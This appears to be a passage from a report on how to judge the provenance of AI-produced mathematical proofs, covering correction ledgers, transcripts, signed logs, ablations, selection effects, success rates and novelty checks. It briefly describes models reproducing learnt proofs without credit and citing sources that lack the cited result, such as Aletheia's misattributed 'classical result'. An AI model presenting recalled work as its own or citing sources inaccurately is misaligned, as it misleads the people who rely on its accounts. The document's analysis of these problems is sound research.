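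*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes recording such decisions in a "dialog report", which numbers the substantive turns of a finished conversation and quotes the human verbatim. The report then counts the turns that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. This "correction ledger" covers corrections by both the human and the AI. A turn is an inflection point if the next answer would have been different without it. For each inflection point, the report gives a quotation, describes what the human and the AI contributed, and notes what the AI could have done better.

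Suppose a researcher asks an AI to compare death rates between hospitals. In turn 12 the researcher tells it to drop the smallest hospitals because their data are unreliable, and the AI writes 3,000 lines of code. In turn 20 the AI points out that the planned statistical test doesn't suit the data, and the researcher changes the plan. The ledger has one correction in each direction, even though the AI wrote nearly all the text. Eigner and colleagues refuse to turn this into a single "AI share", because a conceptual correction and thousands of lines of code have no common unit. They are surely right, and a figure such as 90% would also look precise while depending entirely on what one chose to count.

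The method has had little testing, and Eigner and colleagues did not run it on their own example. A privacy setting controls whether theoretical ideas from a brainstorming session may appear. There are good reasons to protect unpublished ideas, but in some projects hiding such an idea would leave out the most important human contribution.

### What a full transcript can omit

Suppose a company publishes every message from the session in which its agent proved the conjecture about floor tiles from the first section. The transcript shows one prompt, six hours of work by the agent, and a proof. It may be accurate and still leave out most of the human help.

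An engineer may explore the problem with the same model on Monday and learn that colouring the squares is a good idea, then open a new session on Tuesday and describe the floor as a chessboard. The published prompt would contain no advice, but its wording would hint at the colouring idea. The company may also have abandoned nine other runs, which would change what the tenth shows about the agent's reliability.

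Advice can also be built into the harness. Its standing instructions might recommend looking for a colouring whenever a problem involves tiles, and a transcript that starts with the user's prompt won't include those instructions. Such advice spreads from one project to another. Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, acknowledge that they took ideas for their harness partly from a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and partly from a prompt that OpenAI had published with its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in a different field. For First Proof, Google published the fixed prompt used to filter Aletheia's answers, so readers can check it for mathematical advice.

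Transcripts don't show whether a model was trained on similar problems, or what people edited between the model's output and the paper. According to reporting in *Science* cited by Novaknown, the first version of OpenAI's 3-SAT proof was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. As with Aletheia's papers, readers would need the raw output to tell whether the rewriting also filled a gap in the argument.

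### Why a reasoning trace is incomplete evidence

A reasoning trace may not show how a model reached its answer. For the prime-number question in the first section, a model that had memorized 40 from a textbook could produce the same trace as one that had worked it out.

Models can also take reasoning steps without writing them down, so a step missing from the text may still have happened. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wasn't trained to write out its reasoning. They replaced some of the model's layers with components whose activity people can interpret, and found signs of intermediate reasoning steps in the network. The model is old, and the experiment doesn't show how often current models leave steps out.

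A trace can therefore show that something happened more reliably than it can show that something didn't. If a model writes "the instructions suggest a colouring, so I'll try that", we know that it had a hint. Eigner and colleagues point out that small decisions, such as replacing a claim with an easier one, can show up in the trace, though most people who run these systems never open it. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's traces for signs that it had copied published solutions, but conceded that the model could have absorbed a solution indirectly during training.

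### Hashes, signatures and hardware

Cryptography can solve one of these problems, which is that someone might alter a record after the event. The simplest method is a hash commitment:

1. When the run ends, the company feeds the transcript into a hash function such as SHA-256. This turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string.
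2. The company publishes the string somewhere that fixes the date, and keeps the transcript private. If the file is short, it first adds some random characters, because otherwise outsiders could guess the contents and test their guesses.
3. Months later it releases the transcript. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare.

If the strings match, the file existed on that date and nobody has changed it since. But the company could have deleted a hint before computing the hash.

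A signed log reduces this risk by recording each event as it happens. Every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so removing entry 5 breaks the link to entry 6. Software also signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But if the company holds the secret key, it can remove the hint, rebuild every later entry and sign them all again. To prevent this, the company would have to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals during the run, or let the outsider do the signing.

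Hardware attestation adds evidence about which model produced an output. The processor contains a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. When the system starts, the processor hashes the program and the model loaded into a protected part of its memory. The program later hashes the prompt and the output, and the processor signs a statement containing all these hashes. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the published files. If the hardware is secure, this shows which model produced the output and from what prompt. A company could then pass off a mathematician's proof as the model's own work only if the proof was in the prompt, where readers would see it.

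None of these methods shows that the record is complete. The engineer in the tile example could work with an unlogged copy of the model on Monday and then run a flawless attested session on Tuesday.

Research groups can adopt the simpler measures now. The checking tools that Eigner and colleagues built timestamp every call, keep failed calls and save the raw outputs, and their public archive includes a list of SHA-256 hashes. But the timestamps come from the system clock, so anyone relying on the record has to trust the people who control the computer. The record is still good enough for catching honest mistakes, which is the tools' main purpose.

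### Removing the human messages

A complete record shows what people told the system, but finding out how much their messages mattered takes an experiment. The previous section described such an experiment, called an ablation, for a single hint. A run with several human messages needs a more careful version.

Suppose an agent proved a theorem after a person had sent three messages: "try simple spectral bounds", then "Lemma 3 fails when n = 1", and "keep going" when the agent was about to give up. The experimenters repeat the task 20 times with all the messages and 20 times for each change. When they take out a mathematical message, they put an automatic "continue" in its place, so that the agent gets the same number of turns. When they take out "keep going", they let the agent stop. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

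| Version of the run | Successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| All three messages | 16 |
| No suggestion of spectral bounds | 4 |
| No report of the error | 13 |
| No "keep going" | 9 |
| Neither mathematical message | 2 |

The suggestion of spectral bounds made a difference of 60 percentage points. With 20 runs in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 13 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The error report seems to have made a difference of 15 points, but the standard error is 14, and the agent may well have found the mistake by itself. Measuring an effect of that size reliably would take roughly 150 runs per group.

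The message "Keep going" added 35 points, although it contains no mathematics. The company could get the same benefit by adding a line of code that tells the agent to continue whenever it stops. The system would then look more autonomous because it received fewer human messages, even though it was getting the same instruction from code. An ablation should therefore cover the harness's standing instructions as well as the conversation.

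Real conversations are harder to replay than this. If the agent never hears about spectral bounds, it may never write a Lemma 3, and a later message about Lemma 3 would make no sense. Experimenters can save a copy of the run just before each message and continue from there without further help, but removing an early message then removes the later ones too, so its measured effect includes the effects of those later messages. A person can instead write new responses in every run, ideally without knowing which version they are responding to, which is closer to real collaboration but much slower.

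The number of tokens required is another obstacle. The table needs 100 runs, which would use 3.1 billion tokens in total if each used as many as the zeta run. Testing the 3-SAT claim would take fewer, because there should be no human messages to remove. Anthropic could give the original prompt to the same model 20 times, using about 280 million tokens, preferably without internet access because the answer is now online.

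### Two cryptography proofs from one model

Something like this experiment occasionally happens by accident. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that in July 2026 two groups used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to solve the same problem and submitted their papers about three hours apart. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, worked alone, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, worked with Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Ragavan and Sahai had both heard the question in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

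The problem is to encrypt one bit in a quantum state that nobody can usefully copy. An attacker may split the state between two people, Bob and Charlie, before anyone reveals the key. They then learn the key, and both must name the bit without talking to each other. They can win half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance, so a good scheme should keep their chance of winning very close to ½. Both papers give an efficient scheme using n quantum bits and prove that this chance is at most ½ + ½√(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1)), which is about 51.6% for n = 10.

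Ragavan (2026) openly describes steering the model's agents in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*. The agents came up with the scheme after Ragavan asked them to pursue a range of approaches. In the first few rounds, they could only show that the chance stays near some constant above ½, mostly using sum-of-squares bounds. Ragavan then "explicitly pushed" them to look for a proof using simple spectral bounds, which limit how much a matrix can stretch a vector, and gave feedback on their progress. They found a complete proof in the sixth round.

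Under First Proof's rule this is clearly human help, and it looks important. But Ananth and Sahai's construction and proof were, in Ragavan's words, "essentially identical" to his, with one substantive difference in how they prove a lemma. Scientific American reports that they used a system based on the UCLA harness, designed to help models pursue and criticise possible solutions, rather than conversing with the model over successive rounds as Ragavan had. If neither they nor their harness suggested spectral bounds, the model could find the proof without that hint.

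It is hard to make the claim without the "if". When the two groups merged their papers, Ananth and colleagues wrote that the model had found the result in "extended conversations with the authors" on both sides, which fits poorly with the magazine's description. The merged paper includes a table of activities, with "No" for AI use in asking the research question and "Yes" for coming up with the approach, developing the proof and everything else. It no longer mentions Ragavan's push for spectral bounds. Both versions are honest, but the earlier one contains far more detail about steering, which a reader who finds only the merged paper will miss.

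The pair is also not a controlled experiment. Both groups used the same model, so both benefited from whatever it had learnt in training, and both consisted of specialists who could recognise a promising answer. Just before posting, Ananth remembered that he had seen the model's initial scheme somewhere. Anne Broadbent and collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year, and the new contribution was a proof of a much stronger security guarantee for a modified version.

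We also don't know how many others tried. Ananth says that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". If ten people tried this after the talk, eight of them may have failed and published nothing. The coincidence is good evidence that the model could produce the proof with an expert user, and that the proof didn't depend on an idea only one of the groups had. But it is little evidence of what the model would have done for someone who had never heard of unclonable encryption.

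### Reasons for keeping records private

Anthropic's provenance statement gives no reason for leaving out the 3-SAT prompt, and OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results in its October collection. A laboratory could have plausible reasons to withhold records. A log of 14 million tokens is too long for most people to read, and it could help competitors copy the harness or imitate an unreleased model. It may also contain colleagues' unpublished ideas or, in work like the HAWK attack, instructions for breaking a security system.

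The worry about competitors has some basis, since the cryptographers did borrow from a prompt OpenAI had published. But that reuse benefits science, and OpenAI evidently considered the risk of publishing that prompt acceptable. For private or dangerous material, a laboratory could publish a hash of the full log, release a redacted copy and let an outside expert read the original in confidence. The expert could then report whether the hidden parts contain any steering.

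These reasons apply mostly to the model's side of the record, which makes up most of its length. The human side is usually short, so a laboratory could publish the opening prompt, the harness's standing instructions, every later human message and the number of earlier sessions. If "no human input" is accurate, the 3-SAT run had no later human messages, and its opening prompt would probably fit in the provenance statement.

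## How do repeated attempts and human selection change what a success shows?

Suppose the company in the tile example publishes the prompt, the harness's instructions and a complete transcript of the run in which its agent proved the conjecture. Readers still don't know how often the agent fails. The transcript could come from the company's only run or from the best of 500, and these would justify very different expectations about the next conjecture. Readers also need the denominator, the number of problems or attempts from which the reported successes came. A company can improve its odds by trying many problems or by trying one problem many times, so a full account needs both numbers.

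### The odds of at least one success

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if an agent proves a certain kind of theorem 5% of the time, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, which leaves a 92% chance of at least one proof. A developer who runs 50 attempts will therefore very probably have a proof to report, even though the agent fails 19 times out of 20.

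Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misses an idea once tends to miss it again. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance per attempt of solving half the conjectures in a collection, and no chance of solving the other half because they need an idea that it never has. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but 50 attempts at each conjecture will solve only about half of the collection.

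The formula also applies to single attempts at many different problems. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving each of 4,000 problems has a 98% chance of solving at least one and will solve four on average. If its developer publishes those four and doesn't mention the rest, the announcement will look the same as if the system had tried only four problems and solved them all.

### What a person adds by choosing

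A person who picks one output from many adds information to the result, even if they write none of the mathematics. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one of eight outputs adds up to three bits. Picking one of N adds up to log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 outputs. This is an upper limit because someone who picks at random adds nothing useful.

Picking the best of many attempts can explain all of a success or only a small part of it, depending on how unlikely the success was by chance. If 1,024 programs guess at random whether a share price will rise or fall on each of the next ten days, on average one will get all ten days right, because there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Anyone who then publishes only that program's record has supplied all ten bits of its apparent skill. Choosing among 4,000 outputs to find a proof adds at most 12 bits, but random text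 would not contain a valid ten-page proof in 4,000 tries, or even in 4,000 billion. Selection can make an unreliable prover look reliable, but it can't explain how a valid proof came to be among the outputs.

A few bits can still matter a lot. Telling a system whether a conjecture is true or false takes one bit and may save it half the work. A person's choices during a run also add up. If someone picks the most promising of eight partial proofs, lets the agent continue from there, and does this 20 times, they have added up to 60 bits, enough to single out one path among about a billion billion. This is human steering, even if the transcript shows only a series of clicks. For some of the entries in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI picked the best of several attempts. A single choice at the end adds much less information, but it still uses someone's judgement of the proofs.

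Lean can reject failed attempts at a formal proof and accept one that works, so nobody has to read the attempts to select a success. People contribute only the statement of the theorem and the rules for checking it, and they finish both before the first attempt. A system that passes after 3,199 failures has therefore still proved the theorem unaided.

"Pass@n" is the share of problems that a system solves at least once in n tries. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called pass@3200 "far more sensible" after noticing that the task was to write formal proofs, not to give numbers. When the answers are numbers, somebody who already knows the right one has to find it among the 3,200, and a lucky guess counts as a success. Jason Rute called it unfortunate that the same term means such different things in the two settings.

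A fallible checker also approves more wrong results as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs, five of them correct, and its checker rejects 98% of the wrong ones. The checker approves about 20 wrong proofs along with the five correct ones, so four-fifths of the approved proofs are wrong and an expert has to sort them out.

### Aletheia's 700 Erdős problems

This difficulty arose in December 2025, when Feng and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which writes and checks its proofs in ordinary language. They gave it 700 problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős's conjectures, then used AI grading and human experts to assess its answers.

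| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 problems | The four new solutions as a share of this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Candidate solutions | 212 | 30% | 1.9% |
| Solutions that the graders could assess | 200 | 29% | 2% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% | 6% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 1.9% | 31% |
| Credited as new, in full or in part | 4 | 0.6% | 100% |

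For 488 of the problems, Aletheia produced no candidate solution. Of the 200 solutions that the graders could assess, 137 were wrong, despite Aletheia's built-in checker. Another 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős meant to ask, often because the printed wording allowed an easy answer, as with problem 728. The remaining 13 answered the intended question, but nine of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

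One could accurately report Aletheia's success rate as 31.5% (63 of 200), 6.5% (13 of 200) or 0.6% (4 of 700), and which figure is most useful depends on the reader. A referee with 200 solutions to read needs the first, since it means that about two-thirds are wrong. Someone who hopes to get a new result by giving Aletheia an open problem needs the last, which is about one in 175.

The graders' selection doesn't seem to have contributed any ideas to the proofs, so it hardly affects the claim that Aletheia found the four solutions by itself. But the system was less useful because it needed graders, without whom the four would have been lost among nearly 200 others that were wrong, beside the point or already known.

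A good record on exercises didn't carry over to open problems. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the questions and declined the rest. More than 82% of its answers were right, so it solved about half the set. Feng and colleagues ran Deep Think on such problems exactly once per problem at each level of computing power, fixing the number of attempts in advance to rule out cherry-picking.

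The Erdős run is now mainly a historical baseline. It used a base model from November 2025, and Feng and colleagues describe most of the open problems it solved as quite elementary. The run is still valuable because they published the numbers for every stage, which later, far more impressive releases have not always done.

### August 2026: ten results and no count of failures

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. One was the construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite sets of permutations cannot approximate. Mathematicians had long wondered whether such a group exists. OpenAI used an internal version of Astra, which became public in September as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

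OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" but doesn't mention how many problems the model had tried, so readers couldn't calculate a success rate. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean, which provided good evidence that the proofs were correct. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) immediately noted that the number of attempted problems was missing and also asked for the prompts.

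OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that "we did try other major problems without success", according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Three weeks later, the mathematician Persiflage (2026) passed on a rumour in the blog post *OpenAI, updated* that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2%. Persiflage found the rumour plausible but could not vouch for its source. A reader mentioned another rumour, that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results. If so, the number of successes was uncertain too, and Persiflage didn't know how this would change the rate.

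Counting failures also raises the cost of each success. OpenAI put the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem. (Willison read the figure as $2,000 per problem.) If the team tried 500 problems and spent as much on each failure as on each success, the ten results cost about $100,000, which is 50 times OpenAI's figure but still cheap for mathematics of this quality.

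Within a day of the announcement, Alpöge had solved five of the ten problems with Anthropic's Fable model, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Gary Marcus took this as proof that OpenAI had fooled people by leaving out a control group. The criticism is partly fair, since OpenAI could have given an older model the same problems and budget. But OpenAI had removed the problems that Astra couldn't solve before Alpöge started, so Fable's five out of ten is not a 50% success rate on open problems. To compare the two models, someone would have to run both on every problem OpenAI tried.

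Mathematicians still reacted strongly, and Daniel Litt called the results "a big deal". Henry Yuen had spent years on one of the ten problems, which asks how fast the chance of winning a quantum game shrinks when the players must win many copies at once. In 2016 Yuen proved a polynomial rate and left the exponential rate open. A month before the announcement, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the question, and it made little progress. Failed attempts by outsiders, like this one, don't appear in any company's count.

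### October 2026: 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI gave a denominator for its next release. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the unreleased model behind them had attempted about 4,000. The overall rate is therefore 9.3%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release four days later, and their figures give several other rates:

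| Category | Share of the 372 | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as solved or substantially advanced | 100% | 372 | 9.3% |
| Fully solved | 63% | 234 | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases | 27% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% | 156 | 3.9% |
| Published with prompt and summary of the reasoning | 3% | 10 | 0.3% |

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That rules out the round-by-round selection described above, at least for those results. The computing cost was also modest, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert that to between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost the same, each success cost about eleven times that, counting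 the failures.

A single prompt can still contain advice, and outsiders can check only the ten prompts that are public. The number of times the model received each prompt also matters. If it had one run per problem, 9.3% is its average chance of success in a run. If it had ten, and all the problems were equally hard, a chance of about 1% per run would have been enough to produce the same result.

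According to OpenAI, the most famous result did not come from the standard procedure. The model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which would lower that limit to ½. (Alpöge proved the full hypothesis in November.) Leech and colleagues assume that the model's proof took far more than three hours of computing. The typical amount of computing comes from other runs and should not be applied to this theorem.

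OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Other results in the collection also depend on one another. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The collection's answer relies on two of its other new theorems, so an error in either would invalidate the proof.

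The 722 manuscripts had only 17 corrections after four days, which was hardly enough time to find every error. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), expected mathematicians to need months to work through the collection. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and Fortnow (2026) repeats the warning in *OpenAI Math Collection*, above a list marking which results have Lean proofs. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs, so the 42% describes the collection in early October.

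Mathematicians first reacted to what the model had proved, and hardly to how often it had failed. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short responses from them in the days after the release. Tim Santens had thought of the result on the zeta function as "complete science fiction" and expected mathematics to be massively transformed. Roman Sauer found a favourite technique of his own, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. He was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". These are gut reactions, which the site's hosts had asked for, but a specialist who is surprised by a use of his own method is a good judge of whether that use was obvious.

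On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that the company had handed the work to expert "shepherds" to complete. These three results can't just be added to the 372, because the denominator would also have to include the attempts that led to them.

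### What a low success rate weakens

A low success rate mainly weakens claims about reliability. A mathematician who gave OpenAI's October model a new problem of the same sort should have expected it to fail, because the chance of a full solution was about 6%. That estimate assumes that the new problem resembles the 4,000, and the rate depends strongly on how those were selected. Leech and colleagues note that the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. The later problems may have been harder, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models got worse.

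The rate is much weaker evidence against the claim that a system can do something at all. One correct proof is enough to show that it can, and the 3,628 failures don't make that proof any less correct. The October successes include 90 of the 500 problems that an AI-generated ranking lists as the most important in mathematics, so they weren't confined to obscure questions. They also weren't all lucky searches, since only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, which a system might find by testing one candidate after another. Human mathematicians also fail at most of the hard problems they try, and they seldom publish a count of their failures.

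Whether the successes were unaided depends partly on who selected them. Lean can separate good proofs from bad ones without human judgement, but 58% of the October results had no complete Lean proof at the time. Someone, or perhaps another model, had to decide that these were good enough to release. If people decided this only after the runs had finished, they made the collection look better without helping to find the proofs.

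A very low success rate is also a reason to check the successes more closely. A system that could prove nothing new would fail on most problems but occasionally give a perfect answer when the solution was already in its training data. Nine of Aletheia's 13 meaningfully correct solutions were to problems that someone had already solved.

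## How can one tell whether the system relied on other people's existing work?

For five of those nine problems, Aletheia reported that the literature already contained a solution. For the other four, it gave a proof, and people later found an earlier one. Aletheia may have worked out these four proofs itself, or the model may have learnt them in training. The finished text could look the same either way, so other evidence is needed to tell which happened.

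### Lookup, recall, rediscovery and borrowing

Take the conjecture about floor tiles again, and suppose an agent has just proved it. The proof could have come about in any of these ways:

- Lookup: a journal printed a proof in 1983, and the agent found the article during the run.
- Recall: the article, or a textbook that repeats it, was in the training data, and the model reproduced the argument without consulting anything.
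- Rediscovery: the 1983 proof exists, but the model never encountered it and worked out the argument itself.
- Borrowing: nobody had proved the conjecture, and the agent did so with a colouring method that people had developed for other tiles.

An agent that rediscovers a known proof has found it itself, even though mathematics gains nothing new, but one that looks the proof up or recalls it has not. Every researcher borrows methods, and the only obligation is to cite the people who developed them. An agent may also do some of each, for example by recalling the one difficult lemma and working out the rest. It then helps to ask whether someone who had read all the earlier papers would still have needed a new idea.

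Feng and colleagues sorted Aletheia's 13 results into four categories, which match these possibilities only roughly:

| Aletheia's category | Problems | Earlier solution in the literature? | What else could be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | 2 | None found | People missed one |
| Partial AI solution | 2 | None found for the part Aletheia solved | People missed one |
| Independent rediscovery | 4 | Yes, and people found it afterwards | The model recalled it from training |
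| Literature identification | 5 | Yes, and Aletheia pointed to it | Nothing that affects credit |

The label "independent rediscovery" is based on the search of Aletheia's reasoning traces described earlier. That search couldn't rule out recall, so "rediscovery or recall" would have been more accurate. Feng and colleagues themselves warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces without credit something it learnt in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

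People also reuse others' ideas without realizing it. Someone might hear an idea at a seminar, forget the seminar, and have the same idea a year later. Colleagues can often work out which seminars a person attended, but a large model may have trained on much of the published literature, which makes the source of an idea harder to identify. Asking the model doesn't help much. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it and normally keeps no record of which document caused which adjustment, so the model has no reliable way to trace an idea to its source.

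### Searching the literature

A literature search is usually the first test of novelty because anyone can do one without the company's cooperation. Finding the same theorem in an old journal shows that the result isn't new, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that it is, especially for obscure problems.

The answer to Erdős problem 1089 is in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that they had answered one of Erdős's questions, so a search for papers that mention the problem would have missed it. Problem 397, which dates from 1980, turned out to be nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Feng and colleagues name four Erdős results, including the one for problem 397, that people had announced as new AI solutions before earlier solutions were found. They say such duplication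 is very unusual for results by human mathematicians, and that it happened here because many of these problems had stayed open through obscurity and the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention.

Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", and the number of seemingly new solutions does seem to have fallen. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, reports five seemingly new solutions and eight existing ones, while Feng and colleagues now report four and nine.

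How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how likely an earlier solution was to begin with and how likely the search was to find it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has already solved an obscure problem, and that a search would find 80% of such solutions. If it finds nothing, the chance of an earlier solution falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. For a famous problem, the chance might start at 1%, and specialists would notice 99% of published solutions, so a failed search would leave a chance of about one in 10,000.

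The searcher's skill also matters. When GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728, a user named KoishiChan looked for earlier solutions and found none. Sothanaphan gives this weight because KoishiChan had often found earlier literature on problems that AI had supposedly solved.

If a search turns up an earlier proof, someone can compare it with the AI's. The AI proof of Erdős problem 281 differs from the published one, so the model at least didn't copy that proof. Similar proofs are harder to interpret, because an easy problem may have only one natural solution. A shared mistake, or a shared odd constant that neither proof needed, would be much better evidence of copying than similarity alone.

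### Logs, cut-off dates and training data

An investigator can use an agent's log to list every page it opened and every file it read, then check whether any of them contains the solution. This works only if the log is complete, and it can't detect recall, because a model can reproduce a proof from training without opening anything. The references in the finished proof don't reliably identify its sources either. In one answer, Aletheia attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos that exists but doesn't contain the result.

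Cut-off dates can sometimes rule out recall, because a model can't have learnt a proof from its training data if the proof first appeared after those data were collected. This doesn't help with old problems, since a remark from 1981 is older than any model's cut-off. The cut-off for Google's Deep Think fell between the 2024 and 2025 Olympiads, so the model may have seen the 2024 problems. Feng and colleagues don't claim that even the 2025 problems were strictly unseen, because these had been public for six months when the team ran the test. Testers can avoid this difficulty by using problems whose solutions nobody has published.

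The most direct test is to search the training data, starting with long strings of words from the earlier proof. This finds exact copies but misses a translation, or a lecture course that gives the same argument in different notation. Software can pick out passages with a similar meaning for a mathematician to read. A match would show that the model could have learnt the argument, but not that it used it. Testing whether it did would require training a second model without those passages and seeing whether it still found the proof, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model.

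An easier test, which looks for memorised text, is to compare the probability that the model assigns to the exact wording of the earlier proof with the probability it assigns to a new paraphrase of equal quality. If the probability of the original is clearly higher, that suggests the model trained on it. But a model can learn an idea from a document without memorising its wording, so the lack of a clear difference is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on the proof.

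Outsiders can rarely do any of this, because leading AI companies don't publish their models' training data and seldom grant the access these tests need. UC San Diego describes this lack of openness as part of the background to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a call for action that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article about the declaration, asks how anyone can tell whether an AI proof is new or "simply a clever reformulation of existing work". Without the training data, outsiders must search the literature and compare proofs instead.

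### Ten Erdős problems and a geometric conjecture

In October 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. The researcher retracted the claim after others criticised it, according to Feedbagel's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Against Believing AI Hype in Mathematics*. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

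Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke described work of this kind accurately a month later, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They list ten problems for which GPT-5 located a published solution that Bloom's website had missed, and ten more for which it found notable partial progress. The website classed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of that October, but a problem listed as open may already have been solved. GPT-5's searches were useful because, as Sawhney and Sellke point out, mathematicians had wasted effort on problems whose solutions were already in print. The announcement was wrong because it presented solutions found in the literature as new discoveries, which anyone could have seen by reading the papers.

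OpenAI's next prominent Erdős result held up much better. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) dates the announcement to 20 May 2026. The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, which would make a suitably scaled square grid roughly the best arrangement. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample.

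It's very unlikely that the model had found an overlooked solution, because specialists had been working on this conjecture for 80 years. OpenAI also released a companion paper in which Noga Alon and several other independent mathematicians examined and explained the proof. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman said he would accept the work for any journal. Specialists like these can identify which steps are standard, who developed them, and which steps nobody had thought of. Their review is the best available way to tell borrowing from discovery, and the October claim had not had one before it appeared.

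A companion paper can't show how the model arrived at the proof. Futurism quotes OpenAI's statement that AI had "autonomously solved a prominent open problem". Alon and the others could confirm from the proof and the literature that the problem had been open and that the model's answer was correct. But outsiders would need to see the prompts, the logs and the training data to confirm that the model solved it autonomously.

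### The race on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes dispute from the first section is harder to settle because the possible source was unpublished. Before OpenAI, nobody had published a proof of blow-up for these equations, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. But Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge had made progress on a related problem, using Claude and Codex in a personal collaboration that was not an Anthropic project.

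The official prize problem has four versions. Solving version A or B requires a proof that a smooth flow always stays smooth. Solving C or D requires finding a flow that breaks down, and the solution may include a smooth outside force pushing on the fluid. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid with no viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion.

The dates below come mainly from Buckmaster and from OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The interval between the two announcements comes from Quanta Magazine.

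| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI researchers hear that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and launch agents on all the open ones | OpenAI |
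| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean verification and talks to Buckmaster | Both |
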